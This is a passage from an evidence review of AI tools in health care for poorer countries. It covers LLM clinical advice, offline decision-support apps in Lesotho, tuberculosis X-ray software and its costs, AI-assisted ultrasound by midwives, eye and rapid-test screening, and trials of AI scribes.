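Penda's clinics have on-site laboratories and pharmacies, an internet-based record system and regular audits of care. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool might help more in places with lower standards, where there are more mistakes to correct. This is plausible, but health workers there also have fewer of the tests and drugs needed to follow the tool's advice.

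When many of Penda's clinicians began using the new version at once, the AI's replies came too late, and engineers had to rewrite part of the software. A rural clinic with a weak signal could have similar delays every day.

The trial's results apply best to clinical officers in town clinics with electronic records. They are weak evidence about community health workers who visit people at home. These workers may have had only a few weeks of training, compared with a clinical officer's three years, and AI Consult cannot review their notes if they keep them on paper.

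### Treating diabetes and high blood pressure in Lesotho

Two trials in the mountains of Lesotho come much closer to village conditions. They took place in 103 villages, each with a locally elected community health worker. The workers used a tablet app that works offline and follows fixed rules based on national guidelines. The app does not contain an LLM, so the trials tested an older type of decision support.

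Gerber, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Community health worker-led versus facility-based type 2 diabetes care in rural Lesotho*, compared two roles for health workers in diabetes care. In half of the villages, workers with seven days of training for the study could start patients on metformin, the standard first drug, and raise the dose week by week. They also offered a drug to lower cholesterol. The app showed them when to change a dose and when to involve a nurse or doctor. In the other villages, workers gave advice on diet and exercise and referred patients to a health facility for drugs.

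The workers screened 5,785 people and found 252 with diabetes. The main analysis covered the 103 whose blood sugar was too high and whose treatment was simple enough for a community health worker to manage. The researchers had planned to include 240, but diabetes was rarer than expected and they had already screened nearly everyone in the villages.

The main outcome was HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the previous two to three months. After a year it averaged 6.5% in villages where workers could prescribe and 7.1% in the others. After adjustment, it was 0.46 percentage points lower where workers could prescribe, with an interval from 1.14 points lower to 0.22 points higher. A fall of that size would be worthwhile for patients, but the trial was too small to rule out no effect.

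The trial gives stronger evidence that more people got treatment. Among people in the main analysis who were not taking diabetes drugs at the start, 80.6% of those in villages where workers could prescribe began treatment, compared with 41.0% in the other villages. The researchers recorded no side effects from the drugs. During the year, seven of the 120 people with diabetes died in the villages where workers could prescribe, and six of the 132 died in the other villages.

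A larger trial in the same villages did find a benefit (Gerber, Sanchez-Samaniego and colleagues, 2026, *Lay community health worker-led care with mobile decision support for uncontrolled hypertension*). It enrolled 547 adults with high blood pressure. In half of the villages, workers used the app to help them prescribe a pill that combines two common drugs, while workers in the rest referred patients to a clinic. A year later, blood pressure was below 140/90 in 58% of the first group and 48% of the second. The difference was only just statistically significant (adjusted odds ratio 1.52, confidence interval 1.01 to 2.29).

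A few hundred patients were enough because the outcome was common. About half of the patients reached their blood pressure target, whereas treatment failed for only one in 50 at Penda. Researchers could therefore learn more about whether AI helps patients from a trial in people with one chronic illness than from a trial in everyone who walks into a clinic. However, blood pressure is only an indirect measure of the outcomes that matter most to patients, such as avoiding a stroke.

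The result agrees with that of the Chinese blood pressure trial described earlier, in which workers could also prescribe. But the Chinese workers were "village doctors" with far more medical education than most community health workers. Lesotho's workers are lay people who normally qualify after six weeks.

Neither trial shows how much the app contributed. Workers in the comparison villages carried the same tablets but used them only to screen patients and record data. The other workers received treatment advice from the app, but they also had the drugs and permission to prescribe them. Many patients would otherwise have had to cross a mountain or a river to collect their pills, so sparing them the journey may explain most of the benefit. To measure the app's effect, researchers would have to give every worker the drugs and permission to prescribe them, but give only half of the workers the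 app's advice.

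## Can non-specialists use AI to read scans and tests?

The community health workers in Lesotho could manage high blood pressure partly because a cuff gives a number that anyone can read. A chest X-ray, an ultrasound scan or a photograph of the back of the eye normally needs a specialist to interpret it, and many districts don't have one. With AI tools, a nurse or technician with a few hours or days of training captures the image, and software gives it a score, such as a number from 0 to 100 for signs of tuberculosis. The programme's managers choose a threshold in advance, and anyone who scores above it goes on to a further test or a specialist.

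The software is usually an image-analysis model rather than an LLM. Developers train it on many images with known diagnoses to do one task, such as checking a lung for signs of tuberculosis or estimating how many weeks pregnant a woman is.

### What a positive result means

Sensitivity is the share of people with the illness whom a tool flags. Specificity is the share of people without the illness whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the illness, and it depends on how common the illness is as well as on the tool.

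Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, of whom 1% have tuberculosis, with a tool that has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity.

| | Has tuberculosis | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 2,970 | 3,060 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 6,930 | 6,940 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The tool finds 90 of the 100 cases, but only about 3% of the people it flags have tuberculosis. If the programme treated everyone flagged, it would put 33 healthy people on months of antibiotics for every person with the disease. It therefore has to collect sputum from all 3,060 people flagged and run a molecular test such as Xpert, which looks for the bacterium's DNA. That is 34 tests for each case found. In Uganda, collecting and testing one sample and returning the result costs about $18 (Johnson, Isooba and colleagues, 2026, *Resources to implement general population mobile chest x-ray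 screening for tuberculosis*). At that price, the programme would spend about $55,000 on confirmatory tests. These tests also produce some false positives. If one healthy person in 100 wrongly tested positive, the programme would add about 30 false cases to the 90 real ones.

Managers can reduce the number of tests by raising the threshold, but the tool then misses more people. The next table applies accuracy figures from a Ugandan screening programme to the same 10,000 people. The programme's software gives scores from 0 to 1.

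| | Ill people found | Ill people missed | Healthy people flagged | Share of flagged people who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.1 | 90 | 10 | 1,624 | 5.3% |
| Threshold of 0.5 | 79 | 21 | 515 | 13.3% |

The higher threshold requires 1,120 fewer sputum tests but misses 11 more people with tuberculosis. A district with a busy laboratory and few test cartridges might reasonably accept that trade-off, while one with spare capacity might not.

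A flag is much more likely to be correct in patients who already have symptoms. According to WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale*, 10–20% of these patients have tuberculosis, compared with under 5% of people in screened communities. If 15% of 1,000 patients have the disease, the 90%-sensitive, 70%-specific tool flags 135 who have it and 255 who don't, so about 35% of those flagged have tuberculosis.

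### Chest X-rays for tuberculosis

More than 10 million people develop tuberculosis each year, and health authorities never hear about over 3 million of them. X-rays can reveal the disease before a person feels ill, and health workers can now carry battery-powered X-ray machines to markets and villages. AI software that reads the X-rays typically returns a score within two minutes, according to *Personnel time requirements for mobile chest X-ray screening for TB*.

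Since 2021, WHO has recommended software that detects tuberculosis (TB) on X-rays. Programmes may use it instead of human readers in people aged 15 and over, both to screen communities and to sort patients who have symptoms. The recommendation was conditional and based on low-certainty evidence, and it remained conditional in a later guideline (WHO, 2025). WHO's experts reviewed three independent evaluations of three products and found little difference between the software and human readers. They suspected that the software would compare even better in practice, because the doctors who read X-rays in many clinics have no training in radiology. WHO approved six products in June 2025, according to *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), a notice republished by EATG, a European HIV patients' organisation. Anyone who screens positive should still have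 a confirmatory test before starting treatment.

The Ugandan figures come from *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025). Study teams set up tents beside health facilities and in busy places such as markets around Kampala, and screened 52,835 people whether or not they had symptoms. About 83% scored below 0.1. Of 7,219 people with higher scores and a valid sputum result, 382 tested positive.

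Nobody collected sputum from the 43,886 people who scored below 0.1, so Sung and colleagues had to assume how many of them had tuberculosis. At a threshold of 0.1, the software's sensitivity was 89.9% if 0.1% of them (about 44 people) had the disease, but 74.5% if 0.3% (about 132 people) did. The researchers prefer the first assumption, which data from another Ugandan study support, and the table above uses it. A 2025 review cited in *Symptom-agnostic endpoints in tuberculosis vaccine efficacy trials* reported a lower sensitivity of 62%, with a specificity of about 89%.

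The same score can also mean different levels of risk in different people. A 2% chance of a positive sputum test corresponded to a score of 0.47 in men under 40 and 0.89 in women aged 40 and over. Older people have more lung damage from other causes, and men in the study had tuberculosis about four times as often as women. Setting thresholds by age and sex costs almost nothing and raised sensitivity slightly, from 75.0% to 76.9%, without flagging more healthy people.

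Some people the tool seems to flag wrongly may be ill. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest X-ray Computer-Aided Detection Software*, researchers followed 483 South Africans who lived with someone who had drug-resistant tuberculosis. Of those with high scores but a negative routine sputum test, more than 30% later received a diagnosis, either from more thorough sputum tests or during the following years. The share would be lower among people at a market, because this group was at unusually high risk.

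### What it costs to find a case

Johnson and colleagues worked out costs for the same Ugandan programme. An X-ray with a score cost $4.41 per person, and each positive sputum result cost $1,299, including the cost of screening everyone. Lowering the score threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 found extra cases at $1,329 each, and lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 found more at $2,816 each.

The number of people who came affected the cost per positive result more than the threshold did. Teams averaged 47 X-rays a day. At ten a day, each positive result would have cost $3,833. A team that drives for hours to a small mountain village may well see only ten people, so screening is likely to cost the most in areas with the fewest doctors.

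The largest test in such places is a trial by Reither, Vanobberghen and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based tuberculosis screening with computer-aided detection technology alone*. They screened 20,023 adults in 182 villages in Lesotho and three semi-rural neighbourhoods in South Africa to see whether a cheap blood test for inflammation could reduce the number of sputum tests by ruling out people with middling X-ray scores. The X-ray software alone found 72 cases at $5,454 each, but with the blood test it found only 60, at $7,486 each. The researchers also estimated that testing everyone's sputum without X-rays would have cost $6,961 per case, so the software alone saved about a fifth of the cost per case. Testing everyone would have found more cases, though.

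By the end of the trial, 100 participants had confirmed tuberculosis, and 46 of them had no cough, fever, night sweats or weight loss. A health worker who asked only about symptoms would have missed those 46 people. Of the 78 people diagnosed at the initial screening, 70 were taking treatment eight weeks later. For patients, this is the most encouraging result in the research on tuberculosis software, because people who were diagnosed usually received drugs that can cure the disease.

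The trial had no unscreened villages for comparison, so it can't show how many of these people would have been diagnosed anyway, or whether screening prevented deaths or new infections. It also missed many of the people most at risk. More than a third of household adults were away when the team came, and 62% of those screened were women. The Ugandan trial measures how many people in each area start treatment, which is closer to a health outcome, but it is still running. It also compares two tent locations, so its results will be more useful for deciding where to screen than for judging the software.

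### Batangafo and the practical problems

The district hospital in Batangafo, a town in the north of the Central African Republic, uses the software for patients who already seem ill. The medical charity MSF and the health ministry installed it in 2024. When a doctor suspects tuberculosis because of weight loss, night sweats or fever, Clément Daka, a nurse and radiology technician, takes an X-ray and runs the software. Patients who score above 40 out of 100 get a confirmatory test. The whole process takes less than 30 minutes, so staff can isolate the patient the same day. In 2025 the device helped detect 90 of the 203 cases recorded in Batangafo, according to MSF's *Far from Bangui, AI helps screen for tuberculosis* (2026).

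The 90 cases show that a remote hospital can keep such a device working and use it regularly. A doctor had already suspected tuberculosis in each of these patients, so the hospital might have diagnosed them without it. The tool's sensitivity can't be calculated as 90 out of 203, because some of the other 113 patients may never have had an X-ray. Its main benefit may be speed, along with a second opinion for doctors who have little experience reading X-rays.

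*Scanned* (Min, Halton and colleagues, 2025), written by MSF staff, describes good results in a crowded district of Manila, where teams screened over 20,000 people and nearly 5% had confirmed tuberculosis. But the staff have also seen countries leave the software unused or use it incorrectly because nobody provided instructions or support. Scores vary with the X-ray machine, the local population and the software version, so each programme needs to set its own threshold. Reither and colleagues had to reset theirs partway through the trial for this reason. Many users keep the manufacturer's threshold because they don't know they can change it.

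Poor images can produce unreliable scores, and the software often fails to detect that an image is poor. The software is also less accurate in people with HIV or a history of tuberculosis, who make up a large share of patients in southern Africa. A portable X-ray machine with software, accessories and an extended warranty can cost up to $100,000. Some countries allow its use only in a lead-lined room, which removes the benefit of portability. Min and colleagues want donors who pay for the machines to fund confirmatory tests and treatment as well.

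Confirmatory testing may become easier. In March 2026, WHO recommended molecular tests that clinics can run near the patient, tongue swabs for people who can't cough up sputum, and testing several people's sputum together to save cartridges (Kohli, 2026, *WHO recommends near point-of-care tests, tongue swabs, and sputum pooling*). A cheaper second test would let programmes use lower thresholds and miss fewer cases.

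### Ultrasound by midwives

WHO recommends at least one ultrasound scan before 24 weeks of pregnancy, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Fetal Ultrasound in Low-Resource Settings*. A scan can establish the due date, reveal twins and show where the placenta lies. Midwives need an accurate due date to recognise a premature birth or a baby that is growing too slowly. But a sonographer normally has to find exact cross-sections of the fetus and measure them, which takes long training.

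In a "blind sweep", the operator moves a handheld ultrasound probe across the woman's belly along fixed lines, without having to understand the picture, and software analyses the video. In *A mobile-optimized artificial intelligence system for gestational age and fetal malpresentation assessment*, a study with data from Zambia and the United States, novices learned to do this in eight hours. They made three vertical and three horizontal sweeps, and software on a phone without an internet connection estimated the age of the fetus and whether it was lying head down.

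In later research, novices using an AI device could date a pregnancy as accurately as expert sonographers, according to UNC's *AI-enabled device revolutionizes pregnancy care* (2024). *Use of artificial intelligence for gestational age estimation*, which pooled several studies, found that estimates from blind-sweep videos differed from standard ultrasound by 2.55 days on average.

Nurses, midwives and clinical officers at six clinics in Lusaka Province, Zambia, are now trying the method in ordinary care. They use a probe and tablet to check the fetal heartbeat and make the sweeps, then write the due date on the woman's antenatal card. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the product in March 2026, according to *A pilot study to implement artificial intelligence-enabled, point-of-care obstetric ultrasound* (Gazzetta, Matenga and colleagues, 2026). The pilot is studying whether staff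 and patients accept the scans and whether clinics can fit them into a normal day. It is not measuring whether mothers and babies are healthier. The programme also supplies training, supervision, equipment and mobile data that an ordinary clinic would have to find for itself.

The Gates Foundation's *How POCUS is changing pregnancy care in Kenya* describes how Christine Watima, a nursing officer in Bungoma County, felt only one baby but suspected twins. A handheld scan showed two, one of them in the breech position (bottom or feet first), and she referred the mother to a better-equipped facility. Her suspicion prompted the scan, so the story also shows what an experienced nurse adds to a device. *Task sharing for increasing access to obstetric ultrasonography* reports that nurse-midwives in Nairobi's informal settlements made scans and sent them to remote sonographers for review. That arrangement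 still needs specialists, but each can serve many clinics.

Researchers also plan to check how accurately another system dates pregnancies in Kenya, Ghana and South Africa. Its developers trained it on more than 2 million images from over 75,000 women in Australia, India and the UK, according to *Prospective accuracy study on an artificial intelligence-based ultrasound system*, so its accuracy in African clinics needs testing.

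There is less published evidence from Uganda. Okolue writes in *Researchers in Africa are using AI* that Makerere University and its partners have tools that help non-specialists, including community health workers, capture and interpret basic images of the fetus, but Okolue gives no results for these tools. A separate Ugandan pilot, described in *Application of AI to Ultrasonographic Images to Aid the Clinical Care*, will apply AI to scans of women with pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure in pregnancy.

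In Guatemala, Universidad Galileo built a system called NatalIA with community midwives, many of whose patients are Mayan women who live far from any ultrasound machine. The AI only picks out useful frames from the midwife's ultrasound video, and a specialist elsewhere interprets them. In *Development and Evaluation of an AI-Driven Telemedicine System for Prenatal Healthcare*, Barrientos, Pérez and colleagues (2025) gave eight rural midwives an hour's training and had each make two sweeps of a dummy that simulates a 23-week pregnancy. All eight completed the sweeps and found the work easy.

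The software did less well than the midwives. Across their recordings, it reported 77 standard views of the head where specialists counted 40, and 18 views of the heart where specialists counted 38. Barrientos and colleagues conclude that most of its predictions matched the specialists', which seems generous. Real scans may also be harder, because the fetus moves and the mother may be in pain. IDRC's *AI for equitable health systems*, from the Canadian agency that funds the project, calls the first findings at three health facilities promising but gives no figures.

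Sweeps can also go wrong without the midwife noticing. She might move the probe in the wrong direction, hold it at the wrong angle or miss part of the belly, according to *Automated Quality Assessment of Blind Sweep Obstetric Ultrasound for Improved Diagnosis* (2026). The paper describes software being developed to check the quality of sweeps. If such a check works on the spot, the midwife can repeat the sweep before the woman goes home.

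### Do scans help mothers and babies?

The best available data on health outcomes come from Ethiopia's Amhara region, where armed conflict has disrupted care. *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven point-of-care ultrasound* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 108 women who had an AI-assisted scan with 598 who did not. Midwives or nurses did the scans after a short course. They found something abnormal in 12 women and referred all of them, along with two of the 96 whose scans were normal.

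Among women who had a scan, 83% made at least four antenatal visits, compared with 51% of the others. Tian and colleagues suggest that the scans encouraged women to come. But nobody assigned the scans at random, and women who had one were more likely to live in towns and have paid work. More visits could also have led to more scans, since each visit gives a woman another chance to get one.

Health outcomes were no better with a scan. Mothers had complications in 10.2% of births with a scan and 7.5% of births without one. Two babies died in the scanned group and three in the much larger unscanned group. None of these differences was statistically significant after adjustment, and there were too few deaths for the study to detect a worthwhile benefit or a serious harm. A randomised trial in rural Ethiopia should give a better answer. It planned to enrol 1,059 women, compare two AI devices with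 antenatal care without ultrasound, and finish in August 2026, according to Tundra Space's *AI-POCUS to Improve Maternal and Neonatal Health Outcomes in Rural Ethiopia*, a copy of the trial's registration.

### Photographs of the eye

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Laser treatment or injections can often save a patient's sight, but many people notice nothing until the damage is advanced. A nurse can photograph the retina with a special camera, and software can grade the damage.

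An early field study in Thailand showed that AI screening depends heavily on the quality of the photograph. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed nurses using Google's eye-screening software at 11 clinics. In the first six months, the software rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade, often because the nurses could not darken the room. A rejected image meant a referral to a specialist, even if a nurse could see that the eye looked healthy. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because they feared the patients would have to make an unnecessary trip. Slow internet connections also caused delays.

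Results in Thailand later improved. Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed more than 7,600 patients at nine primary care sites. The software had a sensitivity of 91.4% for sight-threatening damage, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists who read the same photographs. Both had a specificity of about 95%. In 2024 Google licensed the software to companies in Thailand and India, which aim to provide 6 million screenings over ten years.

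*Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assessment of Diabetic Retinopathy on Referral Service Uptake* (Mathenge, Whitestone and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial in Rwanda that tested whether AI makes patients more likely to see a specialist. Software screened people with diabetes at four clinics, and the trial enrolled the 275 whom it flagged. Half got their result immediately, while the others waited three to five days for a human to grade their photographs. Within 30 days of hearing that they needed a referral, 51.5% of the first group went to an eye clinic, compared with 39.6% of the second, a difference that was only just statistically significant. It came from the software's speed rather than its accuracy, and almost half of the patients who got an immediate result still did not go. The trial did not measure the effect on patients' sight.

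### Photographs of rapid tests

The simplest image for AI to read is probably the strip on a rapid test, where a line means a positive result. Faint lines confuse people. In *Deep learning of HIV field-based rapid tests*, Turbé, Herbst and colleagues (2021) trained software on 11,374 photographs that fieldworkers in rural South Africa had taken of HIV tests. In a small pilot, the software had 97.8% sensitivity and 100% specificity, and made fewer mistakes than nurses and newly trained community health workers.

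These were trained staff following a set method for taking photographs. Someone testing alone at home might hold the phone badly or read the strip too late. An app could help them avoid these mistakes, but as experience with HIV self-testing showed, most of the difficulty is in getting kits to people and getting those who test positive into treatment.

### Narrow tasks and open-ended diagnosis

The evidence that AI can do a specialist's task is much stronger for images than for open-ended diagnosis. Researchers have checked the tuberculosis software against laboratory tests in tens of thousands of people, many of them in the kinds of places where programmes would use it. In the Rwandan and Kenyan studies, they judged LLM advice against the opinions of doctors who often disagreed with one another. Image tools also avoid much of the difficulty that people in the Oxford trial had with chatbots,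 because patients don't have to know which symptoms to mention and nobody has to choose among several suggested diagnoses.

Errors are also easier to measure and manage when a tool answers only one question. A health ministry can count the cases missed at each threshold and decide how many it will accept. An LLM that advises on any complaint has no equivalent setting, and its errors range from a misread abbreviation to a wrong drug.

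The evidence that image tools improve patients' health is weaker than this difference in accuracy would suggest. Agweyu and colleagues measured a health outcome, treatment failure, in their trial of LLM advice, but found no clear benefit. The large tuberculosis studies mostly measured cases found and money spent. Still, fewer steps separate a correct result from better health in tuberculosis, because a confirmed case has one standard treatment, and most of the people diagnosed in Lesotho and South Africa received it.

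WHO's recommendation covers only tuberculosis, because its experts had no data on how well the software recognises other lung diseases. If a woman with a three-month cough gets a low score, she probably doesn't have tuberculosis, but she may have asthma, heart failure or lung cancer. The health worker who took the X-ray still has to find out why she is coughing, without the software's help.

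## Does AI save health workers time on paperwork?

Health workers who take chest X-rays or scan pregnant women also have to record what they did, often in several places. If AI could do the writing, health workers might have time for more patients, even if they took on no new medical tasks.

### Registers, tallies and monthly reports

In many clinics in poorer countries, health workers enter each patient by hand in a register, a large book with one line per patient. At the end of the month they count the lines and copy the totals onto forms for the district office. *The burden of recording and reporting health data in primary health care* (Siyam, Ir and colleagues, 2021) reports on this work in 80 public clinics, most of them rural, in Cambodia, Ghana, Mozambique, Nigeria and Tanzania. The countries required an average of 34 registers and 35 monthly forms, and the clinics were using more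 than three-quarters of them. The busiest registers had about 25 boxes to fill in for each patient. None of the clinics employed anyone just to handle data.

The researchers also watched 1,360 consultations. In the four busiest services, a consultation lasted 10.5 minutes on average, and the health worker spent 3.6 of those minutes, about a third, filling in records. Staff had overestimated both figures by about 60%. They also estimated that the monthly forms took each of them nine hours a month, which may be an overestimate too.

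Some of this work is duplicated or goes unused. Tanzania had 22 registers for HIV alone. In Kenya, the antenatal register had columns for up to seven doses of a malaria drug, but the monthly form had space for only the first two, according to *Every day they keep adding new tools*. India's community health workers, known as ASHAs, need their records to get paid, and they often keep more than ten registers because each one typically supports claims for a different type of payment. *Community health worker payment processes* reports that ASHAs record the same service several times and commonly take the paperwork home.

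Estimates of how much of their working time health workers spend on paperwork vary widely. Nwankwo, Oyo-Ita and colleagues (2026), in *Does a paper-based information system based on a human-centred design (PHISICC)*, had observers follow staff at 50 clinics in a remote part of Nigeria for about 450 hours. Nearly all the staff were community health workers, though with at least two years of training. Those using the standard forms spent 45.0% of their time on data and 11.9% with patients. The observers favoured days when monthly reports were due, so the usual share for data is probably lower. *Assessing community health workers’ time allocation for a cervical cancer screening* reports that community health workers in Malawi spent 1.73 of 4.74 observed hours a day on administration.

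But in another Malawian district, *A time-motion study of community health workers delivering community-based primary health care* (Aron, Ndambo and colleagues, 2023) found that routine home visits lasted a median of 34 minutes and that writing up each visit took about two minutes. These workers mostly gave health advice and checked for signs of illness. AI could save them very little time on notes, so it would probably help clinic staff and workers who have to report to several programmes most.

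### One antenatal visit, before and after

Suppose a nurse in a Tanzanian village clinic sees a woman who is six months pregnant. She measures the woman's blood pressure, tests her for HIV, gives her iron tablets and refers her to a hospital because her blood pressure is high. She then fills in the antenatal register, the HIV register and the woman's own card, marks a tally sheet, subtracts the tablets from the stock book and writes a referral letter that repeats most of these facts. At the end of the month she counts the antenatal visits for one report, the HIV tests for another and the remaining tablets for a third.

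An AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the record. With one, the nurse could put a phone on the table and say her findings aloud as she works. Speech recognition would turn the conversation into text, and an LLM would pick out the facts, enter them in each form and draft the referral letter. The nurse would correct and approve the drafts. At the next visit, the LLM could give her a short summary of this one.

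An AI scribe can record only what somebody says. If a nurse reads a blood pressure silently, she will have to type it in later. A patient may also not want her HIV result read aloud where others can overhear.

Once every visit is in a database, ordinary software can count the visits, tests and tablets for the monthly report without AI. AI mainly helps get the information into the database.

AI might also help supervisors. Last Mile Health, a non-profit that supports community health workers in Africa, says supervisors often can't see which workers need help, so their coaching is too general. It suggests that AI could identify those workers, offer training to fill gaps in their knowledge and flag odd figures in a district's data. It also proposes letting workers fill in forms by voice. These are ideas for the future, and Last Mile Health gives no measurements of time saved.

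An AI supervision tool would also depend on honest records. *Assessing maternal nutrition policy and programmatic landscape in India* reports that frontline workers feel pressure to show they have delivered every service, and that in many villages they report the wrong number of pregnant women. If the tool flagged workers with the lowest figures, it might send supervisors to the honest ones and encourage others to exaggerate.

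### Trials of AI scribes in the United States

The best evidence on AI scribes comes from American doctors who already type their notes into electronic records. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to one of two scribes or to their usual methods for two months. Doctors using a scribe called Nabla cut their average time per note by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. Doctors without a scribe also got faster, by 18 seconds, so Nabla saved about 23 seconds per note, or roughly 10%. The other scribe, Microsoft's DAX Copilot, made no significant difference.

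A trial at the University of Wisconsin found a larger saving. Its 66 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants received an AI scribe at randomly chosen times over 24 weeks. With it, they spent 21 fewer minutes a day writing notes and 30 fewer minutes working outside normal hours, and their burnout scores fell by 20%, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026). The after-hours figure is unreliable, because it fell to about 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant when Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, removed the most extreme 3% of observations. The saving on notes remained about 20 minutes.

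How often people used the scribe may explain part of the gap between the trials. In Wisconsin, the typical participant used it for 71% of notes, while the UCLA doctors used theirs in only about 30% of visits. A much larger study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), fits this explanation. It compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted a scribe with 6,772 who did not, at five American institutions. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on notes for every eight hours scheduled with patients, and those who used the scribe in at least half of their visits spent 27 fewer. Most adopters had chosen to use a scribe, so they may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

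Pooled research doesn't settle whether AI scribes save time. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review of several studies, estimated that scribes reduce documentation time by 0.24 standard deviations, with an interval from a reduction of 1.10 to an increase of 0.61. Researchers also define time differently. Makhana Mornings' *India's AI-scribe push needs a test beyond faster notes* (2026) reports that a preprint examined 54 studies of scribes and found that 44 had measured time or efficiency, but that their measures were hard to compare.

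Burnout scores among doctors at UCLA improved by about 7% with either scribe, including the one that saved no measurable time. Correcting a draft may be less tiring than writing one, or doctors may enjoy looking at the patient instead of the screen. But participants knew whether they had a scribe, and people who want a tool to work may report less exhaustion. If the effect is real, it could matter a great deal in remote clinics that struggle to keep their staff.

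UCLA doctors also reported that the notes "occasionally" contained errors serious enough to affect care, most often missing information or the wrong pronoun. Checking for these errors uses up part of the time saved.

### Claims of hours saved

The time savings in these trials are far smaller than some reported figures. Emaojo, in *How AI is enhancing access to healthcare in LMICs and underserved communities*, writes that AI saves doctors at Apollo Hospitals, an Indian company, two to three hours a day, but cites no study. American doctors spend about 2.3 hours on documentation for every eight hours with patients, according to research cited by Rotenstein and colleagues. An AI scribe would have to do nearly all of that work to save even two hours. Apollo may be counting other kinds of AI or other tasks, but without a published measurement, the figure is best treated as a company claim.

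Large totals can also mislead. Kaiser Permanente, an American health care company, reported that scribes had saved its doctors an estimated 15,700 hours. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* puts this at about one minute per visit. The total averages just over two hours per doctor for the whole period, since it covers more than 7,000 doctors.

### Local languages and poorer countries

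Scribes are starting to work in languages other than English. At a meeting in November 2026, India's National Health Authority saw a demonstration of a scribe that drafts records in several Indian languages. A doctor must approve each record before it enters the patient's national health account. The demonstration was neither a national rollout nor evidence of better care, according to Makhana Mornings. Singapore General Hospital built its own scribe for English, Mandarin, Malay, Tamil and Cantonese, and it can follow a conversation that switches between languages. An earlier pilot there found the scribe's notes comparable to those of clinicians, according to *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*.

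*A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* found that a scribe produced accurate and thorough notes in real consultations. Doctors surveyed thought it could save them time, but the study did not measure time saved. All these scribes are for doctors, and there seems to be no published trial of one among community health workers in a poor country.

Last Mile Health's main AI project in Ethiopia, HEP Assist, is a clinical advice line, not a scribe. Community health workers phone a call centre, where clinical supervisors use an AI tool trained on the health ministry's protocols to talk them through difficult cases. The service runs in four regional languages. By March 2026, more than 650 workers had used it in over 6,700 consultations. Last Mile Health reports that 90% were resolved, meaning that the worker got the guidance she asked for, not that the patient recovered.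 The service may save workers a journey or a long wait for advice, but these figures don't measure that.

The median consultation took 11 minutes with or without AI Consult in the Kenyan trial, which is the closest thing to a randomised measurement in an African clinic. But Agweyu and colleagues tested a tool built to give advice, so the result is weak evidence about whether scribes save time.

### Clinics that still use paper

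American doctors could start using AI scribes because their hospitals had computerised their records years earlier. A clinic with paper registers has to computerise first, which often adds work. *Implementation Status and Usability of Digital Health Interventions Among Health Care Workers* found that 107 of 120 health workers in Chandigarh, in northern India, said digital systems had increased their workload because they had to enter the same data on paper and on screen. In *Adapting the WHO ANC digital module for the NAMAI study*, a manager described a health worker at a clinic in Rwanda who was too busy to use a new digital antenatal record during the day, so she entered the data through the night.

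Health workers tend to keep paper records as a back-up to digital ones. In Bhutan, vaccination staff kept paper registers in case the power or the internet failed. In *Enhancing health system governance and citizen empowerment in Bhutan*, a policymaker described one health assistant entering data into four systems. An AI scribe that filled in one of them would leave her with the other three and the paper registers. For the scribe to save her much time, the government would have to connect the systems and let her stop using the registers.

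Health workers may ignore a tool that makes their day longer. PATH's *AI and Public Health* (2026), a record of expert discussions, reports that health workers were frustrated by software that listens for signs of tuberculosis in a cough, because they had to repeat the test. Tools that ran in the background were more welcome. A scribe could be one of these tools if the worker doesn't have to keep correcting it.

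### From saved minutes to more care

Even an AI scribe that saves time may not lead to more care. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a study of simulated primary care visits, documentation time fell by 69%, from 36.3% of the visit to 11.2%, but the visits were not significantly shorter. In Rotenstein and colleagues' study, adopters saw only about half an extra patient a week. The researchers suspect some of the saved time went into answering messages, following up test results and checking records.

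The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* describes a commentary in which Kaiser Permanente researchers warned that hospitals could waste the benefit by using the time saved for more visits instead of better ones. But more visits may be what people need in places where they queue from dawn and some go home untreated.

The time AI could save depends on how busy the clinic is. Health workers in the study by Siyam and colleagues saw an average of ten patients a day in Nigeria and Tanzania and 33 in Mozambique. The table assumes that every patient takes the average 10.5 minutes, including 3.6 minutes of recording. It then applies reductions of 10%, as with the better scribe at UCLA, and 69%, as in the simulation.

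| Patients per health worker per day | Time in consultations | Time spent recording | Saved with a 10% reduction | Saved with a 69% reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 hour 45 minutes | 36 minutes | 4 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 33 | 5 hours 47 minutes | 1 hour 59 minutes | 12 minutes | 1 hour 22 minutes |

This is a rough guide, since a scribe that writes American notes well might be better or worse at filling in boxes. A worker who sees ten patients a day isn't turning people away for lack of consulting time. Shorter consultations would give her more time for home visits or her monthly forms, but they wouldn't bring in patients who live too far away or know that the clinic has no drugs. The busier worker could see about ten more patients with the larger saving, but only one more with the smaller.

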